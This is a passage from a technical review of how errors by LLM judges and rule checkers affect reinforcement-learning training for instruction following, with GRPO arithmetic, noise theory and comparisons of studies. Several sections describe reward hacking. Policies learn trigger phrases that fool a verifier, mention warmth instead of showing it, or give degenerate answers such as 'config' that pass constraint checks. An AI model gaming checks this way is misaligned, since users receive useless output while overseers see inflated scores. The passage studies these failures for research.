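A judge that reads a tone instruction loosely would accept a text that mentions warmth but isn't warm. "We value your feelings and wish to express our warmest apologies. Your case is now closed" mentions feelings and uses the word "warmest", but few customers would find it kind. Judges in the conditioning study assessed only whether a text followed a general prompt such as "Describe a place", so the results don't show how often judges make this mistake.

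### Better responses are harder to judge

The judges in IF-RewardBench ranked responses less accurately when a stronger model had written them. Wen and colleagues, who compared four groups of models, think this is probably because the stronger models' responses were better and more alike.

That explanation is plausible, because similar responses are harder to rank even for a judge that hasn't become any worse. Suppose a judge's score for a letter is the letter's true warmth plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that it puts two letters in the right order is then

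Φ(true difference / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the letters are 2 points apart, the judge is right 92% of the time. If they are half a point apart, it is right only 64% of the time.

IF-RewardBench can't separate this effect from others. The groups of models may have answered instructions of different difficulty, and strong models may make different kinds of mistakes as well as fewer. The result is also about rankings, so it doesn't show that judges miss a larger share of the violations in good responses. An experiment could settle this by inserting the same fault, such as one curt sentence, into strong and weak responses.

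### Random and repeatable errors

Suppose two judges each approve half of all cold apology letters. The first chooses at random, while the second approves only those that end "With our warmest wishes". Their violation recall is the same, but only training with the second judge can teach a policy to add that phrase, because the first judge's decision on a cold letter doesn't depend on what the letter says. The first judge's mistakes are also less harmful than they look. When Zeng and colleagues gave full reward to randomly chosen responses, the trained model did no worse as long as they did this at most 10% of the time.

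Current judges seem to repeat most of their errors from one run to the next. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over several runs would remove many of them. When Wen and colleagues tried this with up to nine runs, the rank correlation with human labels rose at best from 0.285 to 0.298 for Qwen-3-32B, and from 0.422 to 0.484 for GLM-4.6, a larger open model. Both correlations stayed far below that of the fresh human team.

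Different judges also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how the three LLM judges had rated the items that Jev, another specialised judge, got wrong with the most confidence. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Among items rated by several people, however, most of these errors were on ones the raters had disagreed about, so some may not be real errors. Verdicts also vary somewhat by chance. In a spot check, GPT-5.6 Luna judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on only 71.

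A policy can't learn from every repeatable error. It has no control over which other criteria are in the judge's prompt, or their order, so it can't learn from errors that depend on them. But it does control how warm a letter is, so if the judge is lenient, it can learn to make letters only just warm enough to pass. It can also learn to write the clear, predictable prose that a judge overvalues, or to mention warmth instead of showing it. Errors in choosing between two good letters of nearly equal quality are probably closer to random, and they matter less because both letters would have served the customer about equally well.

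## How a wrong verdict changes the training update

When a judge wrongly passes a cold apology letter, the effect on the policy depends partly on how the judge scored the other letters for the same prompt. GRPO makes a response more likely only if it scored above its group's average, so the wrongly approved letter is reinforced in some groups but not in others.

### One GRPO step

Once the judge has given each response in a group a reward r, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the response's "advantage":

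A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

For each response, the algorithm then computes the change to the policy that would make that response more likely, multiplies the change by the advantage, and applies the average over the group. This makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Most versions also use clipping, which limits how far a single update can move any probability, and a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the original model.

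Every word of a response gets the same advantage, so if the judge approves a tidy but cold letter, the update reinforces both the tidiness and the coldness.

Suppose the policy writes eight apologies, of which four are warm and professional and four are not. A perfect judge gives the four compliant apologies a reward of 1 and the other four a reward of 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each compliant apology gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each noncompliant one gets −1.

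### Eight apologies and a lenient judge

In batch mode, Qwen3-32B approved 79% of violations in the test by Zeng and colleagues. If it also approves 97% of compliant responses, as assumed earlier, it will approve about seven of these eight letters on average. The chance that it approves all eight is 0.97⁴ × 0.79⁴, or roughly 35%. When it does, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the eight letters.

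The table shows four possible outcomes. The last column gives the total advantage of the four compliant letters. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so the total for the violating letters has the same size and the opposite sign.

| Letters the judge rejects | Chance | Advantage if approved | Advantage if rejected | Total for compliant letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0 | – | 0 |
| One violation | 37% | +0.38 | −2.65 | +1.51 |
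| One violation and one compliant letter | 5% | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |
| One compliant letter | 4% | +0.38 | −2.65 | −1.51 |

In the last row, the judge passes four cold letters and wrongly rejects one warm letter, so the update makes each cold letter a little more likely and the warm one much less likely. In the third row, the judge passes three violations alongside three compliant letters, and its mistakes cancel out exactly.

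Across all possible outcomes, the update favours compliant letters in 56% of groups, favours violations in 5% and does neither in 39%. The average gap in advantage between a compliant letter and a violation is 0.46, compared with 2 for a perfect judge. On average, the update therefore pushes the policy in the right direction, but less than a quarter as strongly as it would with a perfect judge.

Most of that push comes from the few rejections, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies their effect. About 87% of this judge's rejections are correct, so its verdicts still provide a useful training signal. But that figure depends on the assumption that the judge approves 97% of compliant letters. If it approved only 85%, the low end of what Canaverde and colleagues found for other judges, just 58% of its rejections would be correct.

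### Random errors and the sign of J

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when such steps repeat many times. Its central quantity is Youden's J, the share of compliant responses approved (T) minus the share of violations approved (F). A compliant response earns an average reward of T and a violation earns F, so their average rewards differ by J. Subtracting the group mean from both leaves that difference unchanged. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, then gives an average advantage gap of J/σ.

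If q is the compliance rate and η the learning rate, their simplest version gives

rate of change of q = η × (J/σ) × [q(1 − q)]²

The last factor is never negative, so J alone determines the direction of change. Compliance rises towards 100% if J is positive, falls towards zero if J is negative, and drifts if J is zero. Because of the same factor, learning is slow when nearly all the responses comply or nearly all don't, and it never starts if the policy never produces a compliant response.

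For the judge in the example, J is 0.18, so training should go in the right direction. If T were 0.85, J would be only 0.06. Rad and colleagues say that learning speed is roughly proportional to J, so a judge with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. Their formula predicts less of a slowdown for a lenient judge, because σ is small when most rewards are 1. At 50% compliance, it predicts that learning is 3.6 times slower with the example judge than with a perfect one, compared with 5.6 times if speed is proportional to J.

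The researchers tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They used unit tests to get the correct verdicts, then flipped some at random to set J to a chosen value. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt. The table shows the results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved |
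|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction changes at zero, as predicted. Every noisy run was still behind clean training when training stopped, so a developer with a fixed budget would have got a worse model. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether noisy training eventually catches up, as the theory also predicts.

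Rad and colleagues conclude from the two rows with J = 0.3 that false approvals are more dangerous than false rejections. Their formula suggests that this depends on the compliance rate. When 87% of the programs are wrong, a verifier that never approves a wrong one gives few rewards, so σ is small and J/σ is 1.56, compared with 0.68 for the lenient verifier. Above 50% compliance, the lenient verifier has the higher J/σ. At 70%, roughly the rate estimated for tone and other soft constraints, its J/σ is 1.05, compared with 0.74 for the strict one. So random leniency about tone might do less harm than random strictness.

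The theory assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response complies, that training steps are small and groups are large, and that there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, compliance settles at a level that depends on J, so noise can lower final compliance as well as delay it. Zeng and colleagues used a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.001. Rad and colleagues leave LLM judges of creative writing to future work.

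Even random errors differ in how much damage they do. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained models to write programs and compared two ways of flipping 10% of the test results. When they flipped all the results in a group, Qwen3 8B finished with a score of 0.883, against 0.884 without noise. When they flipped the results of individual programs, it finished with 0.863. Flipping a whole group reverses its advantages, but since this happens one time in ten, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. Flipping individual results scrambles the ranking of programs within a group.

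With whole-group flips, average scores late in training stayed within about 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. A judge that misunderstands a tone instruction and passes every letter for that prompt makes this kind of group-wide error, which removes the group's training signal without teaching the policy anything false.

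### Errors the policy can reproduce

A high J offers little protection when the judge's errors depend on something the policy can control. Suppose the judge that passes cold letters ending "With our warmest wishes" is otherwise perfect. If a tenth of the cold letters end that way, T is 100%, F is 10% and J is 0.9, far higher than for any judge that Zeng and colleagues tested. But a cold letter with that ending gets the same advantage as a warm letter, and adding a stock phrase is easier to learn than writing warmly. Once every letter has the ending, the judge approves them all, so J and all the advantages fall to zero and the policy stops getting warmer, even if its letters are still cold.

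Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a verifier that was always right, then made one version that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" and another that accepted any answer containing "python". According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy after training was 85.6% with the correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

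The difference came from the habits that accompany each word. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, usually correctly, while those that learned to write "python" produced code-like text and then made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. If three of the eight apologies end "With our warmest wishes" and two of those three are warm, the phrase's conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +0.33.

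In experiments with many three-word phrases as triggers, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Common triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, where accuracy improved and then stalled. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because the policy stopped using them before they could raise its reward.

In another of their faults, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and training stalled because almost all the responses earned the same reward. This fault closely resembles a judge whose pass mark for warmth is too low, and a policy trained by such a judge could stall in the same way.

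They then halved the range of accepted wrong answers, so that the verifier accepted only those on one side of the correct value. This lowered the initial false approval rate, but both trained models did worse, one of them especially, probably because the errors now all pushed in the same direction. A judge that accepts letters that are too gushing but never ones that are too curt might similarly do more harm than a judge that accepts both.

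Repeatable false rejections did less damage. Two models were trained with a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. One learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic, though later than they would have with a correct verifier.

These faults were artificial, and arithmetic, unlike tone, has a single right answer. Still, consistent false approvals seem to be the main danger for tone as well, because LLM judges miss many violations and mostly repeat their errors from one run to the next.

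### Averaging the verdicts or requiring all of them

How much an error matters also depends on whether the reward averages the verdicts or requires all of them to be passes. For m constraints with verdicts v₁ to vₘ, each 0 or 1, the two rules are

average: r = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

all or nothing: r = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₘ

When the reward is the average of m verdicts, each false approval adds 1/m and each false rejection subtracts 1/m. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an error matters only if all the other verdicts are passes, but then it changes the whole reward. If a 150-word letter exceeds the word limit and the judge wrongly calls it warm, it earns half the reward under averaging and nothing under the all-or-nothing rule.

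The next table gives the expected reward from the example judge for a response with five soft constraints, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

| Constraints violated | Average, perfect judge | Average, lenient judge | All or nothing, perfect judge | All or nothing, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.57 |
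| 5 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.31 |

Relative to the chance variation in their rewards, both rules separate a fully compliant response from one with a single violation about equally well, by 0.39 standard deviations. The first violation lowers the average reward by 0.16 under the strict rule and by 0.04 under the other, but the strict rule's rewards also vary more by chance. False rejections affect the strict rule much more. If the judge approved only 85% of compliant responses on each constraint, a response that satisfied all five would go unrewarded 56% of the time under the strict rule.

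Averaging also protects less than it appears to, because GRPO rescales the rewards. Suppose all eight letters meet the word limit and the reward is the average of the length and tone verdicts. The rewards are then 0.5 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, but GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are identical. As the policy learns to meet the word limit every time, the tone verdict becomes the only one that affects the update under either rule.

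Fan and Yoon (2026) point out in *MetaRubric* that a single false approval can turn a negative advantage into a positive one. Suppose four of eight letters each satisfy four of their five constraints and the other four each satisfy three. With rewards averaged over the constraints, the weaker letters each have an advantage of −1. If the judge wrongly approves one more constraint for one of them, that letter's advantage becomes +0.77.

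Fan and Yoon also tested how often a judge's approval depends on the content it is supposed to reward. They took 1,000 medical answers that a judge had approved on some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied that criterion. GPT-4o-mini still approved 82.0% of the criteria it had approved before, and GPT-5.4-mini still approved 69.8%. In training, a policy would often have earned the same credit without including the content.

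Even without judge errors, averaging the criteria gives the policy different incentives from requiring all of them to pass. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that under averaging, each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward however hard it is, so a policy can gain reward by meeting the easy ones. When all the criteria must pass, the benefit of improving one is proportional to the chance that the others pass. If each of five criteria independently passes half the time, the chance that the other four all pass is only 1 in 16, so improving any one of them adds little reward. If the other four nearly always pass, meeting the fifth is worth almost the full reward.

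Neither rule corrects the imbalance between a reliable checker and a weak judge. Suppose 90% of letters meet the word limit and half are warm, independently of each other. If another 10% of letters met the limit, the average reward would rise by 0.05 under averaging and 0.088 under the strict rule. If another 10% were warm, it would rise by only 0.009 under averaging and 0.016 under the strict rule, because the judge already approves most cold letters. Under both rules, the incentive to fix length is more than five times as strong as the incentive to fix tone.

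There are few direct comparisons of the two rules. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports training Llama 4 Maverick with rewards from a specially trained judge and scoring it on three kinds of instruction:

| Training reward | Complex single requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
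| Average | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The paper reports an average of 55.7 for the mixed reward, but that reward's three scores average 52.8, which would rank it last of the three rewards instead of second. The all-or-nothing reward did best overall. The suggested reasons are that it encourages the policy to meet every criterion and that partial credit lets more of the judge's errors into the reward. The benchmark also counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion, which favours a policy trained on the same rule. Averaging did clearly better on instructions from earlier turns, so the evidence for the strict rule is mixed.

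*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared the strict and partial-credit rules on pairs of IFBench constraints that programs can check, so judge errors played no part. Both rules tended to work when the policy initially met the two constraints about equally often. When one constraint was much easier, the policy sometimes learned both faster under the strict rule, but in other cases the strict rule failed and partial credit succeeded. The best rule therefore depends on the policy's starting point as well as on the judge.

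### The dispute over noise

Researchers disagree about how much reward noise training can tolerate. Two papers from 2025 argued that it can tolerate a lot. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Their model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, compared with 75.9% after clean training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong and came within 5% of the result with correct ones.

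Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call these findings invalid. They inspected 20 of Shao and colleagues' supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the items and trained on the rest. Accuracy on three sets of benchmarks was 8.5% to 10.0% lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box.

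They also corrected a set of 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries. Human errors appeared in 62% of the examples. Models trained on the uncorrected set were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one. In mathematics, five modified training algorithms, including one designed for noisy rewards, didn't reliably recover the performance lost to noise.

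This is good evidence against the result with wrong answer keys, but it doesn't refute the experiment with random flips. Zhu and Kang argue that real verifiers don't flip verdicts at random, which is a fair objection to applying that experiment's result but not to the result itself. Their wrong answers came from the model they were training, so the noise rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. During training, the model earned 149% more reward with the wrong answers than with the correct ones. A judge that prefers the kind of prose a policy already writes could have a similar effect.

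*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, resolves most of the dispute by concluding that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mainly slow learning, wrong answers that follow the model's own mistakes gradually lower accuracy, and false approvals that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. This conclusion fits both the theory and the experiments with triggers.

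It also reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though an unusual training set-up may explain some of the loss.

The choice of model can distort the results in the other direction. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% more than half the time, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

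Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, not style. The closest experiment, in which Zeng and colleagues gave full reward to randomly chosen responses, tested instruction following with hard constraints. The formulas apply to any yes-or-no reward that meets their assumptions, but tolerance of 20% or 40% noise in mathematics is weak evidence of how many errors training can tolerate from a judge of tone.

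For tone, J, like precision, depends on whose opinion counts as correct, a difficulty that mathematics mostly lacks. If J were clearly positive by experts' standards and close to zero by customers', training would make the letters warmer in the experts' opinion, but customers might notice no improvement.

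## Training on hard, soft and mixed constraints

If a judge misses most violations of tone, a developer might do better to leave tone out of training and reward only what a program can check. Zeng and colleagues tested this and concluded that a precise reward matters more than a varied set of constraints. Their results only partly support that conclusion, and another group that trained on the same data found nearly the opposite.

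### The experiment

They prepared hard-only, soft-only and mixed versions of VerInstruct, the 22,000 instructions that Peng and colleagues had built for VerIF. They trained four models, ranging from 3 to 32 billion parameters, on each version. Rule checkers graded the hard constraints and Qwen3-32B graded the soft ones.

It isn't clear how the researchers split the data. They write that 77.7% of the instances have soft constraints and 22.3% have hard ones, but in the original description these are shares of individual constraints. An average instruction has 6.2 constraints, so most instructions must contain both kinds. If the researchers made the two smaller sets by deleting one kind from each instruction, the hard-only instructions had about 1.4 constraints on average and the soft-only ones about 4.8. The sets would then differ in difficulty as well as type, especially under an all-or-nothing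 reward.

The table gives each model's average score on the five benchmarks, where a response counts as correct only if it meets every constraint.

| Model | Before training | Hard-only | Soft-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

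Hard-only training beat soft-only training for all four models. It beat mixed training for two models and lost to it for the other two, and its average score was 0.1 points higher. The abstract says hard-only models "consistently outperform" those trained on mixed data, but the results section's description of the two as "on par" is fairer.

Soft-only training also improved every model's average, even though its judge probably missed about four fifths of the violations. This fits the theory that training goes in the right direction as long as J is positive.

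### Which benchmarks make the difference

Three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints, so the average favours a model that has practised them. Averaging over the four models instead gives a score for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Constraints | Before training | Hard-only | Soft-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Hard | 78.5 | 82.9 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
| Multi-IF | Hard | 56.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 62.8 |
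| IFBench | Hard | 27.0 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 29.4 |
| CFBench | Both | 43.3 | 47.0 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| FollowBench | Both | 63.0 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 66.3 |

Hard-only training leads soft-only training by 2.9 points on the first three benchmarks but by only 0.8 on the last two. Much of its advantage could therefore come from practice on the kinds of constraints being tested. A model trained to keep to word limits should do better on a test of word limits than one trained to sound warm, even if the rewards for both were perfect.

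On CFBench, mixed training beat hard-only training by 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3 points for Llama3.2-3B, and tied with it for the other two models. These leads are close to what chance could produce. CFBench has 1,000 instructions, and if two models get different results on a quarter of them, the gap between their scores has a margin of error of about 3 points. The paper also reports one score for each model and version, without repeated training runs to show how much scores vary.

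Another weakness of CFBench is that an LLM grades it. A policy trained with one LLM judge may learn to score well with another without writing better responses, which would favour the mixed and soft-only models. But a grader too lenient to register an improvement in tone would hide a real benefit of soft constraints. Settling this would require human ratings of the trained models' responses, and Zeng and colleagues collected human ratings only for the untrained model.

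The stronger argument for training on hard constraints alone is that it is faster. With Qwen2.5-32B, each training step took 6.5 minutes, compared with 19.6 minutes for the mixture, and the average scores were nearly the same.

### Higher rewards and lower scores

The soft-only model earned about 4% more reward than the hard-only model during training but scored about 2% lower on the tests. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy was exploiting the judge's biases.

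A lenient judge would produce the same gap without any exploitation. Suppose half of the responses in each set comply. An exact checker would approve 50% of them, but a judge that approves 97% of compliant responses and 79% of violations would approve 88%. The two reward curves also come from different constraints, so their heights aren't comparable. Better evidence of exploitation would be a reward that keeps rising while human ratings of the same responses stay flat or fall.

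Peng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their runs, where rewards from an LLM judge were higher and grew faster than rewards from code. They suggest that hard constraints may be difficult to follow and that the judge may be "easier to fit or hack". Their reward curves don't distinguish between these explanations either.

### Adding noise and adding constraints

To study precision separately, Zeng and colleagues used only hard constraints and deliberately made the reward less accurate. With probability p, they gave a response full reward regardless of the checker's result. If the checker is otherwise exact, the false approval rate is then p and J is 1 − p.

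Scores did not fall for p up to 10%, and IFEval scores rose slightly. Above 10%, performance declined as p grew. The researchers suggest that a little noise usually leaves the ranking within a group unchanged and may encourage the policy to try new kinds of responses.

They then used the gap in violation recall between the judge and the rule checker to estimate the noise level in soft-only and mixed training. At equal noise, the three kinds of training gave almost the same IFEval score. At p = 50%, for example, the scores were within half a point. This is their best evidence that the quality of the reward, rather than the type of constraint, explains the results.

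However, the match depends on a rough conversion. p would have to be about 74% for a checker that catches 81.2% of violations to miss as many as Qwen3-32B does. The injected errors were also random, whereas most of an LLM judge's errors are not. Because the soft-only model was trained less on IFEval's constraints, two different effects could have produced equal scores at equal noise by coincidence.

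The models' scores no longer matched at equal noise on CFBench, and the paper's account of the result is confusing. It states that the hard-only model "significantly outperforms" the other two at equal noise, but then concludes that noisy hard-only training fails to generalise, much like soft-only training. On either reading, the noise level alone didn't determine the score on CFBench, which includes soft constraints.

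In a second experiment, meant to test variety, the researchers trained on a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the constraints in each instruction. Performance peaked at a quarter and then fell slightly. But the experiment changes the number of constraints per instruction more than their variety, and under an all-or-nothing reward, each extra constraint also makes success rarer.

Pyatkin and colleagues instead added up the rewards for separate constraints, and found that training with up to five or six constraints per instruction worked better than training with up to three. They also found that models generalised better when trained on a larger and more varied set of constraints. All their rewards came from programs, so variety can help when the reward is precise. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that variety is beneficial if precision is high.

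### The attention analysis

Zeng and colleagues examined the models' attention weights to find out why training on word limits would help a model follow instructions about tone. These weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text as it generates the next word. Compared with the untrained model, the hard-only model put more weight on the user's request and less on the constraints, while the soft-only model did the reverse. They infer that the hard-only model had learned a general skill of following instructions and could therefore put less weight on the constraints.

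That interpretation is hard to test, because the opposite result could also have been explained. If the hard-only model had put more weight on the constraints, one could have said that it had learned to read them carefully. In the analysis, attention and test scores changed together, but no experiment altered the attention to see whether the scores would change too. The more detailed evidence is a heatmap for a single prompt, which asks for a blog post in the form of a funny riddle. The researchers acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of the supposed skill.

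### The same constraints with different judges

A cleaner test of precision keeps the constraints the same and changes only the judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 56,000 prompts whose constraints all come from IFEval's 25 types. ("Soft" in the title refers to partial credit, not to soft constraints.) A program could have checked every constraint, but in most runs an LLM judge checked responses against a checklist instead, and the reward was the share of items it approved. The checklist listed either the true constraints or ones that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written from the prompt.

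| Judge | Checklist | IFEval after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 73.9 |
| The untrained policy | DeepSeek-R1's | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1's | 82.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1's | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | True constraints | 85.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | True constraints | 86.6 |
| Rule checker | True constraints | 87.2 |

Training with the weakest judge produced no gain. With either GPT-OSS judge and the true constraints, it produced at least 90% of the gain from exact checking, even though both judges made many errors. In a separate check against the programs, the smaller judge approved 87% of compliant items and caught 72% of violations, which gives a J of 0.59.

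This is good evidence that precision matters for training and that a judge doesn't need to be nearly exact. The differences among the last three rows are small for a benchmark of 541 prompts, and Dash and colleagues report the best of several learning rates for each setting. The comparison with Qwen3-32B is more worrying for tone, because in batch mode it caught only about 21% of soft-constraint violations. Checklists also matter, since training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge reached only 75.1 when the untrained policy wrote them.

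### Evidence for mixing

Peng and colleagues ran their own comparison on VerInstruct, starting from Tülu 3 SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. QwQ-32B judged the soft constraints in every row except the last.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code, hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Judge, soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
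| Judge, all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Code for hard, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| The same, with Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Here, soft-only training beat hard-only training on all three benchmarks, including the two that contain only hard constraints. Hard-only training lowered the CFBench score by 4 points. Training with both kinds of reward scored highest on IFEval and Multi-IF and about the same as soft-only training on CFBench.

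Several differences between the studies could explain why the same data gave such different results. QwQ-32B caught more violations than Qwen3-32B in the human-labelled test, and VerIF's averaged reward gives some credit for partial success. The starting models also differed. The studies may also have handled unrewarded constraints differently. Peng and colleagues seem to have left the soft constraints in the instructions and stopped checking them. A policy that is asked for a warm 100-word letter but rewarded only for the length can learn to ignore the request for warmth. If Zeng and colleagues deleted the soft constraints instead, their hard-only model had no such requests to learn to ignore. Neither paper describes this step in enough detail to confirm this explanation.

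The VerIF results have weaknesses too. The researchers used IFEval to choose the best checkpoint, which probably raises the IFEval scores, and GPT-4o graded CFBench. Their CFBench scores also can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. VerIF reports a score of 74 for Qwen2.5-7B before further training, while Zeng and colleagues report 44 for the same model. The higher number looks more like the share of single constraints met, although the paper labels it as the share of instructions fully met.

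The last row is also odd. Replacing the judge of soft constraints lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points but the CFBench score by only 1. One would expect a worse judge of style to lower the CFBench score more, since that benchmark includes style. CFBench scores stayed between 70 and 72 with all four judges the researchers tried alongside code, so the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to show the effect of a better judge of tone.

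*AdvancedIF* offers further evidence that training on judged criteria can help a strong model. The developers at Meta first trained a judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as that of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Training Llama 4 Maverick with this judge produced the gains described earlier on the *AdvancedIF* benchmark and raised the model's score on MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, from 37.4 to 40.3. Its IFEval score hardly moved, from 89.9 to 90.0. The developers didn't try hard-only training, so these results don't show that judged criteria work better. Also, o3-mini graded both benchmarks on which the model improved.

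A developer can also train on the two kinds of constraint one after the other. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first used preference optimisation, which trains a model to produce a good response rather than the worse ones paired with it. They generated the worse responses by removing or reversing a soft constraint in the instruction. For example, reversing a request for a warm apology would produce a cold one. They then trained on hard constraints with rule checkers. They report that both stages contributed to the final scores.

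This method avoids using a judge to assess tone at every training step. However, its bad examples are deliberate violations, which are easier to distinguish from good responses than failed attempts at warmth are, so the first stage may teach only that easier distinction.

### When exact rewards go wrong

Even a precise rule check measures only the constraint it tests, so a letter consisting of the single word "Sorry" satisfies a limit of 120 words. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on rule checks raised their Tülu model's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of chat quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding the preference reward model described earlier brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30, losing most of the gain in following constraints.

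Zeng and colleagues report a much larger drop after rule-based training, 76.8 points in mathematics, for another model from the same project. But they measured it against the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5, while their model had started from a version without any instruction training, so rule-based training may not explain the whole drop. The Tülu model, which had the usual training first, lost only 1.1 points on the same test.

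The most thorough study of the problem is *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026). It uses a program to check whether a response meets the constraint, and LLM judges to score from 1 to 10 how well the response answers the underlying request. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that scored 9.33 without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the program's check but scored 2 from the judges.

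Training made such answers more common. Yoon and colleagues trained models in five set-ups, using programs to check the constraints. The models met the constraints on 27.0% of IFBench prompts before training and 44.9% after, while their average quality score fell from 4.51 to 2.96. One trained model, asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, replied only "config".

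An LLM assigned the quality scores, so they are open to the same doubts as any LLM judge's scores, though most readers could see what is wrong with "config" without a judge. The scoring also ignores the constraint, and a strange constraint can force a good writer to produce a worse answer. But quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training, so the constraint can't explain the whole decline.

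Their results also bear on whether hard-only training transfers to soft constraints. All five models got worse, by 3.9 points on average, on the semantic requirements in ComplexBench, a separate benchmark. The share of fully correct responses on FollowBench fell for four of the five, whereas Zeng and colleagues found that hard-only training helped all four of their models on that benchmark.

The source of the constraints may explain the difference. For VerInstruct, a model wrote constraints that existing responses already satisfied, so a natural answer always existed. The other training set adds constraints to requests more or less at random, excluding only contradictory ones, so the easiest way to satisfy them can be to stop answering the question.

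### The CALIF correction

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) × p(y | x)

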